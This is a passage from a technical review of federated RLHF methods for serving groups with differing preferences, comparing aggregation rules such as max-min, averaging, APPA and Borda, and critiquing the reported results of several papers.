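where F_g is client g's expected loss, λ is a set of weights that add up to one, and Λ contains the mixtures to prepare for. If Λ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, which gives the minimum rule. This offers a reason for the rule that does not depend on any theory of fairness: average satisfaction cannot fall below the worst group's level, whoever turns up.

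A smaller Λ gives a milder rule. If each of the three groups will make up 20% to 60% of users, the lowest possible average reward is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.79 for A, compared with 0.83 for B and 0.82 for C. These limits may be easier to justify than a choice of α because they are claims about the user population that someone could check. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) continues this approach and notes that the true proportions may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

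*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantee for new data is weak because it depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone may have only a few hundred. It therefore protects collections of clients instead of individual ones. Demographic groups are already collections, but a country with few survey results can still have the least reliable score, and a worst-case rule may base the training on that score.

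*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) aims to make accuracy more uniform across devices, using an idea from capacity sharing in wireless networks. Its objective, q-FFL, is to minimise Σ p_g F_g^(q+1)/(q + 1), so a client's influence is proportional to p_g F_g^q. Setting q = 0 gives ordinary federated learning, and larger values give more influence to clients with high losses. With 1 − r_g as the loss, the groups' losses for A are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If q = 1 and all p_g are equal, the groups' shares of the influence are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. These shares depend on the ratios between losses, whereas those in Park's family depend on the differences between rewards.

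In RLHF, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to each group's expected reward under the policy:

max_π [ min_g E_π[r_g] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

In each iteration, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and runs a PPO update on that group's reward alone. If group membership is unknown, an earlier stage infers the groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their comparisons, retrains each model on the comparisons from its assigned people, and repeats both steps.

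This rule differs from taking the minimum for each answer. Suppose a policy earns 1.0 from one group and 0.4 from another on one question, and the reverse on a second question. The minimum is 0.4 on both, so the per-answer rule would rank this policy below one that earns 0.6 from both groups on both questions. But switching would lower each group's average from 0.7 to 0.6. MaxMin-RLHF keeps the first policy, and so would APPA, because the two groups have equal past scores. Park's rule with α = −10 has the same flaw as the per-answer minimum, because it also combines rewards one answer at a time.

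Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the policy trained on a single pooled reward with the policy that would be best for group u, and prove that u's loss is at least proportional to ε(1 − η)/β². Here η is u's share of the feedback, and ε is positive if u's choices differ from those of some reference group by more than any other group's do. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose the most. The steps in the proof sketch seem to give the square of ε(1 − η), a weaker bound that leads to the same conclusion. The theorem is an argument against pooled rewards, but it does not show that a max-min policy removes the loss, because that policy must also give every group the same answers.

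Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea to DPO by minimising the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. (They call their method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, the more common meaning of the abbreviation.) At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one of the groups, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of its loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and uses the group's weight in the policy update. A correction for group size stops large groups from gaining weight just because the algorithm draws from them more often. They prove that if the loss is convex, as it is when only the model's last layer is trainable, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

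In Group Robust Preference Optimization, the weights build up over the whole of training, so if one group's loss stays slightly higher than the others', its weight eventually approaches 1. In APPA, older results gradually count for less, and a constant gap in scores leads to a constant ratio of weights. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be "overly conservative" and offer a version that mixes it with the average.

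The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, which removes much of the conflict between labels, so it mainly corrects for groups that have little data or are hard to learn. In the survey loop, the prompt names no group, so reweighting has to make results worse for one group to improve them for another.

Using the loss to identify the worst-served group can single out the wrong one when some groups choose more consistently than others. The loss cannot fall below 0.67 nats for a group that picks one answer 60% of the time, but it can reach 0.33 for a group that picks it 90% of the time. A worst-case rule may therefore concentrate on the first group after the model has learned its preferences perfectly, even though the model could still improve for the second. The survey rewards avoid this problem because a perfect match earns 1 from every group.

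### Averaging as a voting rule

Ordinary RLHF also combines people's preferences, although nobody chooses the rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random person prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any ranking, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally.

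Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the other answers with probability 0.6, so its average is 0.6. Y beats X with probability 0.4 and Z with probability 1, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although 60% of people like X best. Without Z in the comparisons, X would have won, so the result depends on which other answers are in the data.

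A Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-application chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information that poorer students need most. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, including the information raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. It also warns that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

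Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, and judging the answer by a low quantile. This resembles a softened minimum rule that does not need group labels. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. With one version of the model, the harmful reply scored higher on 32% of prompts, but this fell to 13% when answers were judged by the 1% quantile.

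Pooling the groups' comparisons and averaging their separately learned rewards can give different results, even when every group has equal weight. In the earlier example, where two groups pick the first answer 90% and 20% of the time, pooling with equal weights gives a reward gap of 0.20, while the groups' separate gaps average 0.41. The preferred answer can also differ. If two groups pick the first answer 75% of the time and a third picks it 2% of the time, the pooled probability is 51%, which narrowly favours the first answer, but the average reward gap is −0.56, which favours the second.

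The survey loop averages rewards that groups compute from predicted survey shares, so the Borda result does not apply to its average rule. The Borda result would apply if the groups trained reward models on their members' comparisons. Each group's reward would then rank answers by a Borda count within the group, and the server would average or reweight these rewards.

### Comparing the size of different groups' rewards

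All these rules except the Borda count use the size of the rewards, so they face an old objection from economics and social choice theory that numbers describing different people's satisfaction may not be on the same scale. Park and colleagues use numerical rewards partly because of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of fairness and consistency conditions. Numerical rewards avoid this problem only if they are comparable across groups.

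The average rule needs a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for every group, but not a common zero. The minimum rule, Park's rule with any α other than zero, and APPA all depend on which group's reward is lower, so they need a common zero too. But under the Bradley-Terry formula each group's zero is arbitrary, so Group 1's rewards could all be 0.3 lower. Its rewards for A, B and C would then be 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70, and the minimum rule would choose C instead of B. With past scores of 0.65, 0.90 and 0.70, APPA would give Group 1 a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.07. The average rule would rank the answers as before.

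Park and colleagues' axiom of translation independence hides this difficulty. As printed, it allows a different constant to be added to each person's rewards, and only the average rule satisfies that version. The other rules in the family satisfy the axiom only if the same constant is added to everyone's rewards. The paper also proves that its reward rules match a set of rules for combining choice probabilities, assuming that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound. But the proof also needs the sum of exp(reward) over all answers to be the same for everyone, which a common lower bound does not guarantee.

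A common unit is no easier to establish. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large reward gap means people choose consistently, and people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them. In the example with the 75%, 75% and 2% groups, the third group outweighs the other two because its members almost always agree. They may care deeply about the question, or they may be careful raters who all noticed the same small flaw.

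One response is to standardise each group's rewards, as Lu and colleagues do. This puts the rewards on a common scale by assuming that every group has the same amount at stake. If one group hardly cares about any of the questions, standardising inflates its small differences in reward until they count as much as another group's large ones.

Nash's bargaining solution, which Park and colleagues mention as a possible extension, does not require comparing the sizes of different groups' rewards. It maximises the product Π (r_g − min r_g), where min r_g is the lowest reward that group g could receive. Multiplying one group's rewards by ten, or adding a constant to them, does not change which answer wins. In the example, the lowest possible rewards are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and the products are 0.125 for A, 0.136 for B and 0.144 for C, so C wins. However, the rule still needs a baseline for each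 group, and how bad a group's worst case is affects its bargaining position. The Borda count also avoids comparing sizes, but it has the drawback shown by the Pell Grant example.

Defenders of the survey loop have a better reply, because every group applies the same formula. For every group, a reward of 1 means a perfect match, and a gap of 0.1 means the same distance between distributions. On this reading, the minimum rule guarantees each group a certain level of accuracy, which is a coherent aim even if nobody can compare how much the groups care.

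But the common formula does not treat all groups alike. On a question with three ordered options, a group split evenly among them can never give a Wasserstein reward below 0.5, while a group that unanimously chooses the first option can give a reward as low as 0. Worst-case rules will therefore tend to favour united groups with opinions at one end of the scale and to treat divided groups as easy to satisfy. Switching to Jensen-Shannon rewards also raises the fairness index for answer A from 0.984 to 0.998. APPA would then use the plain average, and even if its adaptive weights were active, Group 3's weight would be a little over one half instead of 0.82.

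## What the tests of these rules found

Srewa and colleagues have tested the rules on the full loop twice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025) compares the adaptive rule with the average, the minimum and the maximum on one model and one survey. *APPA* (April 2026) leaves out the maximum but uses three models and two surveys. In both papers, training on the groups' rewards usually gave better results than supervised fine-tuning alone. The evidence that the adaptive rule beats plain averaging is weaker than either paper suggests.

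### The first comparison

The December experiments used Gemma-2-2B and treated every country in the Pew global survey as a client. They covered six rewards. Three compare probabilities: the Wasserstein distance, cosine similarity and KL divergence. The other three compare rankings: the Borda score, Kendall's tau (a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1), and a binary reward that equals 1 only if the whole ranking is correct. Srewa and colleagues trained 36 policies, one for each combination of reward and rule on the distribution task and one for each combination of ranking reward and rule on the ranking task. All of them started from a supervised baseline, a model fine-tuned on survey answers.

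For predicting distributions, the paper recommends the adaptive rule with the Wasserstein or cosine reward, which gave a fairness index of about 0.99. But the supervised baseline already had indices of 0.98 and 0.97 on those two measures. Both are well above 0.9, the December threshold for plain averaging, so the adaptive weights were probably not used in these runs.

The scores fit this explanation. With the cosine reward, the adaptive and average rules both had an average Kendall score of 0.28 and a worst-group score of 0.19, while the minimum rule had 0.34 and 0.21. With the Wasserstein reward, the adaptive and average rules both had a worst-group Kendall score of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the minimum rule and 0.43 for the maximum rule. Their average and worst-group Wasserstein distances also matched. The recommended configuration is in effect averaging, so its results can't support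 the paper's claim that the adaptive rule serves the worst-off group better than averaging does.

The KL reward allows a real comparison, because the baseline's index on that measure was only 0.88. The adaptive rule did slightly worse than the average there. Its worst-group Wasserstein distance was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the average (lower is better), and its worst-group Kendall score was 0.18, compared with 0.29.

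The results table also gives the baseline an impossible pair of values, an average Wasserstein distance of 0.10 and a worst-group distance of 0.08. The worst-served country's distance from the policy's answers cannot be below the average.

On the ranking task, the baseline's Borda index was 0.87, so the adaptive weights were active at least early in training. Training on the Borda reward gave these Borda scores:

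| Rule | Average score | Worst-group score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule has the highest average and the highest index, but the average rule has the highest worst-group score. The paper's discussion reports the adaptive rule as best on worst-group score because it uses 0.61, which is that rule's average score in the table. It makes the same mistake for the policies trained on the binary reward, where it gives the adaptive rule a worst-group score of 0.53. The table gives 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the average rule. The claim that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served countries on this task rests largely on these two errors.

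Among the policies trained on Kendall's tau for the ranking task, the maximum rule produced the highest worst-group Borda score, 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the adaptive rule, 0.41 for the minimum and 0.40 for the average. This is surprising because the maximum rule can in theory neglect every group but one, and the paper warns of "worst-group collapse". The rule probably did well because the countries' predicted answers are similar, so an answer that suits one country well also suits most of the others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may make it relatively easy to serve all groups together, and they suggest testing the rules where preferences conflict more.

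### Three models and two surveys

With the threshold of 0.99 in *APPA*, the adaptive weights were active at the start of every run. Srewa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which have between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. The clients were countries in one survey and American demographic groups in the other. Each survey had two tasks, which made twelve combinations of model, survey and task, and they tested three rules in each. They held out one fifth of the questions for testing, but used the same groups as in training.

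Each cell of the table gives Gemma's average score, worst-group score and fairness index. All three are based on the measure used as the reward, which was Jensen-Shannon for the countries' distributions, Wasserstein for the American groups' distributions and Borda for both rankings. Higher is better for all three.

| | Countries, distributions | Countries, rankings | American groups, distributions | American groups, rankings |
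|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.682 / 0.672 / 0.94 | 0.461 / 0.434 / 0.83 | 0.763 / 0.658 / 0.93 | 0.383 / 0.255 / 0.59 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.786 / 0.779 / 0.94 | 0.339 / 0.329 / 0.83 | 0.835 / 0.714 / 0.93 | 0.471 / 0.318 / 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.834 / 0.808 / 1.00 | 0.475 / 0.420 / 0.87 | 0.858 / 0.828 / 0.99 | 0.500 / 0.312 / 0.71 |
| Average | 0.839 / 0.812 / 0.97 | 0.469 / 0.359 / 0.85 | 0.860 / 0.823 / 0.96 | 0.518 / 0.309 / 0.68 |
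| Adaptive | 0.861 / 0.843 / 1.00 | 0.511 / 0.461 / 0.89 | 0.872 / 0.842 / 0.99 | 0.503 / 0.315 / 0.71 |

The clearest benefit was for the American groups' distributions, and it came more from training on the groups' rewards than from the choice of rule. After supervised fine-tuning, the lowest-scoring group was 0.121 below the average. Training with any of the three rules reduced this gap to between 0.030 and 0.037 and raised the average.

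*APPA* reports as its main result that the adaptive rule improved the worst-group score by "up to 28%" over averaging. This figure comes from the countries' rankings, where the worst-group score was 0.359 with the average rule and 0.461 with the adaptive one. The untrained model scored 0.434, so the average rule left the worst-served country worse off than no training, while the adaptive rule improved the score by 6%. Most of the 28% therefore reflects how badly the average rule did in this setting.

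The advantage over averaging was also large for the other two models on the same task, at 17% for Llama and 22% for Qwen. The index never came near 0.99 in the reported ranking results, so the adaptive weights were probably active throughout. This makes these three settings the best evidence for the rule. The advantage ranged from 2% to 10% on the American groups' rankings. It was between 2% and 4% on distributions for Gemma and Llama in both surveys.

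For Qwen on the countries' distributions, the advantage was 15%, mainly because the average rule failed to train the model. Under that rule, the average score fell from the untrained model's 0.730 to 0.726, and the worst-group score fell from 0.723 to 0.706. The other two rules raised the average above 0.8. Something went wrong in the average rule's run, because a fair compromise between countries cannot explain why training for a higher average reward lowered it. A second run might show whether this was chance.

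The supervised baseline also behaved inconsistently. Fine-tuning on the most common answer lowered Gemma's average ranking score for the countries from 0.461 to 0.339. Srewa and colleagues call this drop a known consequence of training on majority labels, but the same training raised Llama's score from 0.363 to 0.461 and Qwen's from 0.326 to 0.360. It also did not clearly neglect minority opinion in the countries' distributions, where Gemma's worst-served country was only 0.007 below the average.

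### Where the adaptive rule lost

On the American groups' distributions, Qwen's average score was 0.823 with the minimum rule and 0.780 with the adaptive one. Srewa and colleagues suggest that such a small model responds too weakly to the Wasserstein reward for the adaptive weights to steer it. They did not test this explanation, and the same model responded well enough to the minimum rule.

The results were also weak on the American groups' rankings. For Gemma, all three rules left the worst-served group slightly below the supervised baseline (last column of the table). The same happened with Qwen, where the worst-served group scored 0.239 with the baseline and 0.230 with the adaptive rule. Reinforcement learning raised the average score for both models, but not the score of the group it was meant to help. For Llama, the worst-served group's score rose from 0.253 to 0.285 with the adaptive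 rule, and further, to 0.294, with the minimum rule.

The adaptive rule had a higher average score than the average rule in at least ten of the twelve settings. This is odd because the average rule trains directly for the highest average reward. If both runs have converged, another rule should beat it on that measure only because of differences between training and test questions. Probably either some of the average rule's runs were still improving after five epochs, or the two rules produced updates of different effective strength. Part of the adaptive rule's lead may therefore come from faster optimisation instead of a better balance between groups. Longer runs, with a learning rate tuned separately for each rule, could distinguish between these explanations.

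The trade-off that motivates the adaptive rule is also hard to find in some of the results. Averaging is supposed to lower the worst-served group's score, and the minimum rule is supposed to lower the average. For Gemma and Llama on the countries' distributions, the two rules' average scores differ by at most 0.005 and their worst-group scores by at most 0.004. Averaging is slightly ahead or level in all four comparisons.

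Srewa and colleagues plotted scores for Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt, Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and India. With Gemma and the adaptive rule, they report scores between 0.88 and 0.89 for all eight countries, about 0.2 above the untrained model. But the average over all countries was 0.861 and the lowest score was 0.843, so the plot shows only countries that scored above average and omits the one that scored lowest.

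### What the fairness index misses

Both papers rely heavily on the fairness index, which depends on the spread of the groups' rewards relative to their mean. If three groups all have a reward of 0.3, the index is 1. If their rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.99. The first result therefore scores higher, although every group's reward is at least 0.4 higher in the second.

The index measures spread relative to the mean, so it also rises when every group gains by the same amount. Rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give an index of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for the same gaps around a mean of 0.8. This accounts for part of the index's improvement during training. With the adaptive rule, Gemma's average score on the countries' distributions rose from 0.682 to 0.861. If the absolute differences between countries on each question had stayed the same, that rise alone would have raised the index from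 0.94 to about 0.96.

The index and the worst-group score can also move in different directions because they average at different stages. The index compares the groups on each question and then averages over questions, while the worst-group score first averages each group's rewards over the questions. The untrained Gemma had an index of 0.939 on the countries' distributions, and its worst-served country was 0.010 below the average. With the adaptive rule, the index rose to 0.9994, but the gap grew to 0.018. Before training, different countries did badly on different questions, so the differences largely cancelled out. After training, the differences on each question were much smaller but fell more consistently on the same countries. The worst-served country's score still rose from 0.672 to 0.843.

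In the December experiments, the index barely differed between the rules. On the Wasserstein measure, all 24 policies trained for the distribution task had an index of 0.98 or 0.99, including those trained with the maximum rule.

In *APPA*, the minimum rule's Jensen-Shannon index on the countries' distributions exceeds the average rule's by exactly 0.0300 for all three models. This is hard to explain, because the two rules' average and worst-group scores are almost identical for Gemma and Llama but differ by about 0.08 for Qwen. Three separately trained models would be unlikely to produce such a regular difference, so it may come from how the software calculated the index rather than from how the policies treat the countries. The paper does not discuss the pattern, so the average and worst-group scores are a safer basis for comparing the rules.

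Other measures of inequality have the same problem. *From Efficiency to Equity*, by Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, adapts the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index and the Kuznets ratio from economics to preference learning. In their usual forms, these also measure only how unequal the groups are, so equal rewards of 0.3 would score as perfectly fair. The same is true of the gap between the average and the worst-served group. The worst-group score avoids this problem because it measures the level of reward, which is 0.3 for the worst-served group in the first example and 0.7 in the second.

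### Predictions in place of people

All these scores measure agreement with the preference predictor rather than with people's actual answers, although Pew published results for many of the country-question pairs. If the predictor makes the groups look more alike than they are, every rule will appear to treat them more equally than it does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write that a claim to represent a population should rest on observed human responses, with the number of respondents and the uncertainty reported for each subgroup. Uncertainty matters most when the differences between methods are small, as with the 2% to 4% improvements on distributions. Their survey identifies 29 works that state a goal and an empirically grounded population to judge it by. It cites *APPA* but does not include it among the 29.

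They also warn that the percentages a model reports, the probabilities it assigns to answers and the answers it gives when sampled are different things. The loop trains only the reported percentages, so a policy could learn to write that 65% of people would choose an option and 20% another, and still give the same opinion to every user who asks the question directly. The experiments did not test for this.

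A model can also score high while predicting no support for an opinion that some of the group hold. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group divides 70%, 20% and 10% among three options, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model's Jensen-Shannon reward would be 0.94, which is higher than any average in *APPA*'s results for the countries' distributions.

### Single runs by one team

Neither paper reports repeated runs with different random seeds or gives error bars, so the size of the chance variation is unknown. Comparing the two papers suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the rule. Both used the Borda reward to train Gemma-2-2B on countries' rankings. With the average rule, the worst-group score was 0.47 in the December paper and 0.359 in the April one, a slightly larger difference than the one behind the 28% figure. Averaging also scored 0.02 higher than the adaptive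 rule in December but 0.10 lower in April.

Between the two experiments, Srewa and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning by a factor of ten, halved the size of the adapters in reinforcement learning, changed the adaptive rule's threshold, and moved from questions with exactly four options to questions with varying numbers of options. Any of these changes could have affected the result, but a conclusion that reverses under such changes needs several runs per setting before anyone can rely on it. *APPA* keeps the threshold, the temperature and the memory of past scores fixed throughout and leaves a fuller search to later work.

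No other team appears to have replicated either experiment. It is also unclear whether the results would carry over to the models people use. The largest model in the tests has 3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the policy only answers multiple-choice questions. A free-text answer that presents several views may satisfy groups that would pick different options, or its tone may offend one of them.

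Srewa and colleagues name longer texts, code and creative writing as the next step, and describe designing group rewards for such tasks as an open problem. Some federated work on preferences already uses free text. For example, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* reports experiments on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. Its method is meant to adapt to different users' preferences, however, so the paper does not test how a server should combine conflicting rewards for one shared policy.

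## Serving disagreeing groups with more than one model

A shared policy gives every group the same answer, however their rewards are combined. Training a separate model for each group allows different answers, but each model learns from less data, even about questions on which all the groups agree. Personalised federated learning aims to share what clients have in common and separate only what differs.

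*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several general methods. Per-FedAvg trains a shared model to perform well after a few steps of training on a client's own data. Ditto trains a separate model for each client, with a penalty for moving away from the shared one. FedPer and FedRep share most of the network but give each client a private "head", the last part, which produces the output. Another well-known method, IFCA, trains several shared models, and each client joins the one with the lowest loss on its data.

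### Clusters of clients

Wu and colleagues apply clustering to preferences. Their basic method, FedBis, uses a single binary selector to label pairs of answers. The extended version, FedBiscuit, trains three or five selectors:

1. All selectors start from the same pretrained language model. Randomly sampled clients train one selector for 50 rounds, then the next, so the selectors end up slightly different.
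2. The server sends every selector to every client. Each client measures the selectors' losses on comparisons that it has set aside and reports the results.
3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If a cluster is too large, the server moves some clients to their next-best selector, until cluster sizes differ by at most one.
4. In each round, a sample of clients trains the selectors of their clusters. The server repeats steps 2 and 3 at fixed intervals.
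5. After training, the server's language model writes pairs of answers. Each selector votes for one answer in each pair, and the server trains the language model on the winners with DPO.

Keeping the clusters equal in size ensures that every selector is trained on more than a handful of clients. The vote also makes it harder for the language model to earn approval by exploiting one selector's mistakes. With 200 clients and three selectors, however, regrouping takes 600 downloads, as many as 60 ordinary rounds with ten clients each.

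FedBiscuit has several evaluators but still produces one language model, and the evaluators' majority vote can ignore a minority's preference every time. Suppose 60% of clients always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. With three equal clusters, the minority can fill one and make up a fifth of another, so B always loses two votes to one. FedBis has the same problem, because a selector that gives A a 60% chance of being preferred labels it the winner. Majority voting among clusters can even choose an answer that most clients don't prefer. If 55% of the clients in two clusters prefer A and nobody in the third does, A wins with the support of 37% of all clients.

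Wu and colleagues tested both methods on 6,553 Reddit posts. A judge model, Auto-J, compared Gemma-2B's summary of each post with one written by a person. Gemma-2B won 67.3% of these comparisons before any preference training. The table shows its win rate after training with different selectors.

| Model used as selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, three selectors | FedBiscuit, five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
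| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

Both methods did far better than FedDPO, which scored 49.0%. FedDPO, from *OpenFedLLM* (2024), is FedAvg with local DPO training of the language model. Wu and colleagues suggest that it failed because the clients' comparisons contained texts unlike the model's own output, whereas their methods train the model on pairs it generated.

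They attribute the weak effect of clustering to the consensus the annotators had reached in their meetings. That consensus could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 8 to 13 points with the Qwen selector or a gain of about 6 points with the Gemma selector.

FedBiscuit's update rule may explain some of the losses. After each round, the server sets selector u to

φ_u ← (1 − Σ p_m) φ_u + Σ p_m φ_u^m

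where the sums run over the sampled clients in the cluster, φ_u^m is the copy that client m has trained, and p_m is that client's share of all the data. With 53 clients of equal size, five of them sampled and three clusters, Σ p_m averages only 0.03. The selector therefore moves 3% of the way towards the new copies, while in FedBis the new copies replace the old selector entirely. The warm-up takes 150 of the 500 rounds, and the small moves in the other 350 add up to about 11 full ones. With five selectors, they add up to about five. If the software follows the printed formula, the selectors hardly learn anything after the warm-up.

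The differences on question answering are small, although Wu and colleagues consider clustering the better method there. After training on prompts from a safety dataset, LLaMA-2-7B beat GPT-4 in 5.6% of comparisons with three selectors and 5.3% with one, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3 points. Gemma-2B did worse with three selectors (4.0%) than with one (4.6%).

### One starting model that each client adapts

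*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* challenges the assumption behind clustering that a client needs a starting model that has never been averaged with opposing preferences. It uses a synthetic benchmark with four groups that differ in preferences on level and humour. The experiment compares reward models trained for 200 rounds, or centrally for the same number of updates. Each client then adapts its starting model with ten training steps on its own data.

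| Group sizes | Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ten steps | Average margin of wrong predictions | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One central model on pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% | −15.8 | 21% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One central model per true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | −12.4 | 26% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% | −2.3 | 92% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | FedAvg | 61.8% | 61.8% | −27.0 | 2% |
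| 15, 15, 5, 5 | FedAvg, sampling groups equally | 55.0% | 92.4% | −3.7 | 91% |

With balanced groups, the FedAvg model starts at chance level, but after ten steps it beats models trained separately for each true group. The paper's explanation is based on the reward margin, which is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's reward. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct.

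To predict any client's choice, a reward model has to recognise which answer is at PhD level. Every client's data trains this skill, and clients differ only in which level they prefer. When the server averages their models, the result combines what all clients have taught about recognising the level, while their opposing preferences largely cancel out. The margins stay close to zero, so a few steps on a client's own data can correct a wrong prediction. A separate model for each group learns the skill from only a quarter of the clients.

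When the groups are unequal, their preferences no longer cancel. For 97% of the FedAvg model's wrong predictions, a training step would move the margin in the right direction. But the margin on wrong predictions averages −27, and ten steps are too few to bring it above zero. If each round includes one client from every group plus one chosen at random, the margins stay small and adaptation works again.

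Unequal group sizes cannot be the whole explanation. The clients split 30 to 10 on level but 20 to 20 on humour, so their preferences about humour should have cancelled out. Yet the starting accuracy was 98% for the group that preferred elementary, humorous answers and near 10% for the group with the opposite preferences. The model must therefore have strongly favoured humorous answers too.

The margins are also suspiciously large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% majority corresponds to a margin of 1.1, and an even split to zero. Client drift could inflate the margin on level, because averaging models that have each moved far towards their own optimum leaves a large margin in the majority's favour. The pooled central model has no client drift, so overfitting is a more likely cause there. Each prompt seems to have gone to only one client, so the model could memorise individual choices.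 Stopping its training earlier might have produced a better starting point and reduced FedAvg's apparent advantage.

The true groups are unknown in practice, so the paper proposes FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), which finds them first. For half of the rounds, the server trains several temporary models and, every 20 rounds, reassigns each client to the one with the lowest loss. It then discards these models and trains a new reward model, sampling the discovered groups equally and giving each the same weight in the average. With four temporary models, FedGD recovered the true groups exactly. With two, it separated the clients only by preferred level, but accuracy after ten steps was still 91.0%.

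Doubling the training to 400 rounds removed most of FedGD's advantage. With the same unequal groups as before, ordinary FedAvg reached 90.6% after ten local steps, compared with 92.4% for FedGD, and both reached 93.8% after 80. The failure at 200 rounds was therefore not inevitable, and the paper concludes that imbalance slows training but doesn't prevent it. The 400-round results come from a single random seed.

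FedBiscuit's clusters did much worse in this longer test, reaching 66.9% after ten steps with balanced groups. The paper treats this as evidence against group-specific models, but the test used FedBiscuit's update rule. With 40 clients, five sampled per round and four clusters, that rule again moves each model only about 3% of the way towards the new copies. Central training on the true groups reached 92.2%, so undertraining is a more likely cause than clustering itself.

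Personalisation helped much less with the 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. After 240 local steps, accuracy was 64.4% with FedGD and 63.0% with FedAvg. This difference could be due to chance, because each annotator had only 50 test comparisons, or 1,700 in all, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using a larger reward model, Gemma-2B, raised accuracy more, to 72.4% with FedGD and 71.5% with FedAvg.

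These experiments stop at training personal reward models. To tailor answers to each client, a developer would still have to train a separate policy for each one, or sample several answers from a shared policy and return the one the client's reward model scores highest.

### Private parts inside a shared model

Clients can also keep part of the language model private throughout training. In FedPDPO, Zhu and colleagues freeze the original network and let the clients train a shared LoRA adapter, which the server averages. Each client keeps its own head, which turns the network's internal representation into word probabilities, and a small adapter that feeds into it. It also trains a private reward head that scores whole answers. The margin used for DPO becomes

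Δ = Δ_policy + w · s · Δ_reward

where Δ_policy is the usual DPO margin, Δ_reward is the difference between the reward head's two scores, s brings them to the same scale, and w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. In each round, a client first trains its private parts with the shared adapter frozen, then trains the shared adapter with the private parts frozen.

With ten clients and pairs of film reviews, FedPDPO correctly predicted 85.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 80.4% for the best alternative, FedRep with DPO, and 76.5% for ordinary FedAvg with DPO. These are averages over five runs, which varied little. Without the reward head, FedPDPO's accuracy fell to 81.9%, so much of its lead over FedRep came from the extra reward signal. Zhu and colleagues divided the pairs among clients by the size of the reward difference within each pair, which gives clients different kinds of pairs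 but doesn't make them prefer opposite answers.

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces pFedDPO, which reverses the arrangement by having clients train the whole base model together and keep their LoRA adapters private. Each adapter is meant to absorb its client's individual preferences, so that the client's updates to the base model conflict less with those of other clients. This saves no communication, because each client uploads changes to the whole base model in every round, while clients in FedPDPO upload only an adapter.

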